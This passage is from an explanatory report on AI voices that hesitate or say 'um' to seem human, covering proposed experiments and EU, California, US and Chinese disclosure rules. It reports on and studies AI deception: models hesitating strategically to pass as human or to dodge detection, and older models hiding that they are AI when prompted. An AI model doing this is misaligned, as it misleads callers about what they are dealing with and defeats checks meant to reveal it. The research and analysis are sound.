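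Li and colleagues' specially trained judge would also be unsuitable, in this case because it outperformed people. It would probably identify the information line as a machine with or without the "ums", so it couldn't show how many callers would be fooled.

Having other people read or listen to the calls afterwards is not enough either. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked raters whether chatbot messages showed empathy, the raters' agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.62 for claims about a personal history, which are easier to check. The callers are the best source for what they believed. Software can still count the "ums" and time the pauses if it works from the audio or a transcript that keeps the fillers.

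### Habit or strategy

An experiment on callers would show how hesitations affect people, but not why a particular model produces them. A model might hesitate regardless of who is listening, because its training recordings or instructions led it to. Or it might hesitate strategically, producing more "ums" when they would help it achieve a goal.

The text models that Wang and colleagues tested showed little sign of using fillers strategically. They rarely used fillers unless instructed to, and then often put them on the first word. They also spread them too evenly across replies. If fillers occurred independently at a constant rate, the variance in the number per reply would equal the average. The ratio of variance to average was between 0.6 and 1.0 for the prompted models, which suggests that they were adding a similar number to each reply to satisfy the instruction. For the rule-based program,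 the ratio was between 1.15 and 1.29.

These patterns can show that a model is following an instruction, but naturally placed "ums" would not rule out strategy. A model might place them well because it was trained on human conversation, but a capable model might also do so to avoid detection.

A better test would vary whether sounding human helps the model. Researchers could have a voice agent phone a simulated restaurant to book a table, without telling it how to speak. For some calls, they would give the agent a background note that the restaurant hangs up on machines, and for others, a note that it welcomes them. An agent that hesitates out of habit should say "um" about equally often in both kinds of call. If it says "um" more often when told that the restaurant hangs up on machines, it may be trying to pass for human.

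The notes might also affect the agent's speech in a less calculated way, for instance by making the call resemble tense conversations in its training data. To test this, the notes in a further set of calls would say that the restaurant hangs up on machines and uses software that treats every "um" as a sign of a machine. An agent that hesitates strategically should then hesitate less, while one that is only imitating tense callers should not.

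This kind of test costs little because it needs no human participants. Suppose the agent averages four fillers in a 100-word call under one set of notes and five under another, and its fillers are spread as unevenly as the rule-based program's were at their most uneven. With the same power as before, about 92 calls under each set of notes would be enough to detect the difference.

Questions about identity need a similar comparison. An AI voice that says "um" before answering "Are you a real person?" might be stalling, but people also hesitate when asked something strange. Researchers should compare this delay with the one before an equally odd question that gives the AI nothing to hide, such as "Are you standing up?"

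If the model writes out its reasoning before it speaks, researchers can also search that text for a plan to sound human. Finding one would be strong evidence of strategy, but its absence would be only weak evidence against strategy, because the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. A voice model trained without text may not write out any reasoning to search.

The remedy depends on whether the model hesitates out of habit or in order to pass for human. A developer can probably reduce a habit by changing the training recordings or the prompt, and callers would be better informed as a result. A model that is trying to pass for human might respond to a ban on "um" by adding breaths or background noise. The developer would then have to address the goal itself and test the voice again for cues that nobody had thought to ban.

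## Disclosure rules for humanlike AI

A company can tell callers that a machine is speaking even if it doesn't know why its voice model hesitates. European Union law has required this disclosure in most cases since 2 August 2026. Rules elsewhere are narrower, and nearly all of them concern whether the speaker is a machine rather than its manner of speaking.

### Who must tell whom in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* contains the official wording.

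Under the article, a provider doesn't have to disclose the use of AI if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The article also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI working undercover for the police, but not systems that the public uses to report offences, such as an AI answering a police hotline.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish the provider from a "deployer", who uses a system professionally. If a pharmacy subscribes to a software company's ready-made phone agent, the software company normally has to build in the notice, but if the pharmacy has an agent developed and runs it under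 its own name, the pharmacy has that duty. Companies outside the EU have the same duty when they offer their systems there.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to finished systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A developer who turns a voice model into a phone agent must therefore make sure callers are told they are talking to an AI, but a company that only supplies the model to developers may not have to. The Commission encourages model makers to help by building disclosure into the model.

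The duty to disclose also applies only when the AI deals with the person directly. An employee who uses an AI's suggestions to answer a customer doesn't have to mention them. But a company must still disclose the AI even if an employee could step in. A service that mixes human and AI replies must disclose the AI ones unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. Article 50 has no rule for humans who stand in for an AI, as in Meta's test, where human contractors quietly made calls for an AI agent.

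The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and explained in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By 5 November, its web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the text in 23 languages and described it as adopted.

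Companies had to start telling people on 2 August, even if their systems were already on the market. A grace period until 2 December covered the separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the output of older generative systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National authorities do most of the enforcing. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its AI Office takes over when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

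### What a caller should hear

The European Commission recommends that phone calls begin with an explicit spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it. Notices in the terms and conditions, watermarks that only software can detect, and vague words such as "assistant" are not enough either.

The wording of a disclosure affects how clearly it identifies the caller as a machine. In 2018, Duplex called itself "Google's automated booking service." "Automated" suggested a machine, but a busy receptionist who then heard it say "um" might have concluded that an employee of the service was calling. "I'm an AI" would have made that mistake less likely. The Commission also expects an agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone to disclose whom it is acting for. If its makers can't predict whether the agent will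 reach a human, they should instruct it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach one.

Each person must be told that they are speaking with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. If a receptionist hands the phone to a manager, the manager must be told too. An AI that chats about the weather for a minute before identifying itself has told the receptionist too late, because she may already have drawn conclusions from the way it speaks.

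One prominent notice that a system is an AI is usually enough. The European Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary where mistakes are more harmful or more likely, as with children, elderly people, health or financial advice, and AI companions. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

That last requirement is the most relevant to hesitation. Suppose an AI voice says "um" several times and the caller replies, "Don't worry, love, I was nervous in my first week too." She evidently thinks she is talking to a new employee, so the AI should correct her even if it said at the start of the call that it was an AI. Article 50 doesn't require a correction if she knows it's an AI but thinks it is nervous.

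### When the use of AI is obvious

To use the exception for obvious cases, a provider first has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it wasn't aimed at. It then has to show that an average member of that audience would recognise it as AI. The European Commission wants the exception kept for cases with "almost no doubt left", and says people's general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean they will recognise one.

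The factors it lists include "writing or speech patterns" and whether a voice sounds robotic or human. It doesn't name "um" or typos, but these are clearly patterns of speech and writing, so added hesitations should make the exception harder to claim.

Hesitations in an AI's speech will rarely decide whether its provider must disclose that it is AI. A provider can't rely on the exception for obvious AI if the general public can use the system and that public includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious. The provider of a pharmacy's phone line, for example, can't rely on it whether or not the AI says "um".

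Hesitations could matter more for systems that might otherwise be exempt from disclosure. The Commission's examples include code-review chatbots for professional developers, assistants for trained staff, voices in home appliances and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. An oven that hesitates before giving a temperature is still obviously a machine. But if an internal helpdesk's AI answers on the same number as the human staff, a well-placed hesitation might leave an employee unsure which they are talking to.

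The provider has to show that it is obvious that the voice is an AI. To argue that hesitations make little difference, it could cite Jacka and colleagues' experiment, where "uh" and "um" had no reliable effect on how humanlike an agent seemed. But if the provider added the hesitations because its own tests found that they made the voice sound more human, those tests are evidence against it.

The disclosure rules exempt systems that exist only for research, so scientists can study whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation without telling participants when they are talking to an AI. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example. A company that tested fluent and hesitant versions of its sales agent on real customers could not use this exemption.

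A company that gives the notice can still break EU consumer law, which separately prohibits misleading people about a product's main characteristics, even when the use of AI is obvious. A paid advice line that used pauses to suggest research it had not done might break that law, though a court would have to decide whether a pause can mislead customers in this way.

### California's laws

California's Bolstering Online Transparency (BOT) Act came years before the EU's disclosure law but covers far less. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot is prohibited only if the user intends to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The user must also be trying to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not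 liable.

Suppose a sales bot in an online chat makes and corrects a typo so that customers will take it for a person. Its owner may well have broken the law if the bot also gives deliberately false information about the price, but probably hasn't if that information is true, even though customers are equally mistaken about who is typing in both cases.

Intent is also hard to prove when nobody chose the hesitations. A prompt that requests "ums" to make customers think a person is speaking would be good evidence, but there is no such instruction to find if the voice picked up its pauses from recordings, as Block says of Dessa. The Act applies only to public websites and applications, so an ordinary phone call probably falls outside it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the Act, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

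California's newer law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires an operator to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, even if the operator did not intend to mislead anyone. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours during continuing conversations that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

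Hesitation could matter more under California's test than under the EU's. Suppose that one in five users would mistake a fluent AI companion for a person, and that adding hesitations raised this to three in five. The EU would require a notice for both versions, since neither is obviously a machine. In California, the operator could argue that the fluent version would not mislead a reasonable person, but this argument would be much weaker for the version with hesitations.

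The law covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for customer service and stand-alone voice assistants that neither build a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The pharmacy's voice is therefore exempt. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts that companies will remain unsure which products count.

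The notice rule can fail to apply even in a clear case, such as that of the man whose companion app feigned shyness. He knew the app was an AI, so it didn't mislead him on the one point the rule covers. California added to its protections on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. These measures may protect a child who has grown attached to a chatbot, whatever the child believes about it.

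### US phone calls and China's companion rules

American federal law on phone calls is mainly about consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to have permission before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a mobile phone, and it also limits the use of such voices in calls to homes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. This classification depends on how the caller produced the voice, so adding hesitations doesn't change its legal status, even if listeners think it is human.

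The caller must identify the business responsible for the call, but the 2024 ruling did not require the voice to say it is an AI. The Commission proposed that requirement in August of that year. Two of the most common situations fall largely outside the consent rules, which do not cover calls that customers make themselves, like the one to the pharmacy, and mostly exclude calls to business landlines, like a restaurant's.

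In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating to interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would have to tell users prominently that they are not talking to a person, and remind them when they first use the service, when they log in again, or when they seem to be growing too dependent. After two hours of continuous use, it would have to suggest a break. A shy stammer could help bring a product within the draft's scope because it imitates a human way of communicating, but the draft does not restrict stammering itself.

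### Developers' own rules

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and these apply even where there is no disclosure law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets businesses give the model a different name and personality. But Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and businesses can't turn that rule off. The rule covers only sincere questions because a user who sets up a story and asks a character whether she is human doesn't want the story interrupted. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, commits its models more generally to honesty and transparency.

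Unlike these rules against denial, Article 50 also protects people who never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. A written rule also protects people only when the model follows it. In Gausen and colleagues' tests, older models almost always hid that they were AI when a developer told them to in the prompt.

A voice system could also always disclose that it is an AI and still say "hmm, let me think" after it has already worked out its answer. A general commitment to honesty would seem to rule this out, but a developer would have to train or instruct the system not to do it.

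### Whether disclosure changes reliance

Disclosure corrects the mistaken belief that an AI is a person, but it doesn't remove every effect of its humanlike manner. In an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues, a chatbot seemed more humanlike when it made typos and corrected them, even to people who knew it was a chatbot.

The European Commission says one purpose of telling people that a voice is an AI is to help them avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The notice seems likely to make people warier of everything the voice says, but unlikely to make them better at picking out which answers to check, because "This is an AI" contains no information about which answers are wrong.

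There is good evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can make them warier. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as well as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. The researchers attribute the drop to customers seeing the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot.

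This is a very large effect, but buying something is different from relying on advice. The customers who declined may have avoided a bad deal or missed a good one. Few people had spoken to a capable AI at the time of the experiment, so a notice may put off fewer people now. It probably still puts off some, since businesses were hanging up on Meta's Muse in 2026.

Whether general wariness helps depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose callers to the pharmacy act on 80 of every 100 answers without checking, and a notice lowers this to 60, affecting right and wrong answers equally. As before, a check takes 3 minutes and acting on a wrong answer wastes a 30-minute trip.

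| Wrong answers per 100 | Wasted trips avoided | Time saved on trips | Time spent on 20 extra checks | Net result for callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes saved |
| 10 | 2 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | No difference |
| 5 | 1 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes lost |

So a notice that made people equally suspicious of every system would help the callers of a bad one and slightly inconvenience the callers of a good one. People still have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even when it saves them no time, so this isn't a reason to withhold the notice. But it is a reason to doubt that a notice alone will help people judge when to rely on an AI. Lavnikevich's participants knew they were questioning an AI and still believed more than half of its wrong answers.

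### Comparing the remedies

A notice at the start is only one of several possible remedies, and they correct different mistakes.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Taking the machine for a person, if the listener hears and understands the notice | False beliefs about thought, doubt or feeling | A few seconds, and some people hang up |
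| Repeated notice | The same mistake in people who missed or forgot the first notice | The same false beliefs | Interruptions, which people learn to ignore |
| Truthful answer on request | The uncertainty of anyone who asks | The mistake of anyone who never suspects | Almost nothing for an honest company |
| Audible marking throughout | Taking the machine for a person at any point in the call | False beliefs about thought, doubt or feeling | A less pleasant voice, and a sign that people have to learn |
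| Limits on added hesitations | Some false beliefs about thought, doubt or feeling | Taking an otherwise humanlike voice for a person | A less natural voice, and a rule that is hard to enforce |

For a short call, the notice at the start gives the most benefit for the effort involved. It also prevents the most serious mistake, believing the AI is human, before the voice can make that mistake more likely. Truthfully answering callers who ask whether they are talking to an AI takes so little effort that there is no good case for leaving it out, but it can't replace the notice.

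A reminder every three hours suits long conversations with an AI companion but does nothing for phone calls, which rarely last that long. Even in long conversations, users may stop noticing a fixed reminder, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". Reminders triggered by events should work better on the phone. The voice could say again that it is an AI when someone new joins the call, or when a caller says something that would only make sense if it were human, such as asking when its shift ends.

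Audible marking could be a faint tone under the speech or a deliberately synthetic voice. It would help people who join a call late or miss the opening sentence. But a background tone could make speech harder to follow for people with hearing loss, who are among those a clear AI voice could help most. A robotic voice might also bring back the discomfort that made people hang up on early versions of Duplex.

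Fraudsters won't use any of these notices or markings, and if honest companies do, a voice without a notice will seem more trustworthy. If 100 calls come from 50 people and 50 AIs, and none of the AIs announce themselves, a listener who can't tell the voices apart should put the chance that a given caller is an AI at 50%. If 45 of the AIs announce themselves and the other 5 belong to fraudsters who don't, the chance for an unannounced caller falls to 5 in 55, or about 9%. The listener is right to be less suspicious of unannounced callers on average, but every AI among them is fraudulent. Disclosure rules therefore need to go with advice that works whatever the voice sounds like, such as hanging up and ringing the bank on the number printed on the card.

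Of the remedies in the table, only a limit on added hesitations targets the beliefs that listeners keep after they are told the voice is an AI. A complete ban on "um" would be a mistake, because it would also remove hesitations that cover a real delay or belong to a character in an audiobook. The limit might be impossible to apply to a voice that learned to hesitate from recordings, because nobody could tell which of its hesitations someone had added.

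A narrower rule could cover only developers' deliberate choices. It could bar them from delaying a finished answer to make it seem considered, or from scripting a stumble to suggest that an AI companion has feelings when they have no reason to think it does. Auditors could check the software and its prompts for both. When the system is actually waiting for search results, the developer could have it say so.

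The case for such a rule is strongest for companion apps, where users usually know they are talking to an AI and a company can profit from what they believe about the AI's feelings. The case is weaker for a pharmacy phone line that has just identified itself as an AI. An unnecessary "um" might lead a caller to waste three minutes on a check, but a regulator could help callers more by making sure the line gives the correct opening hours.
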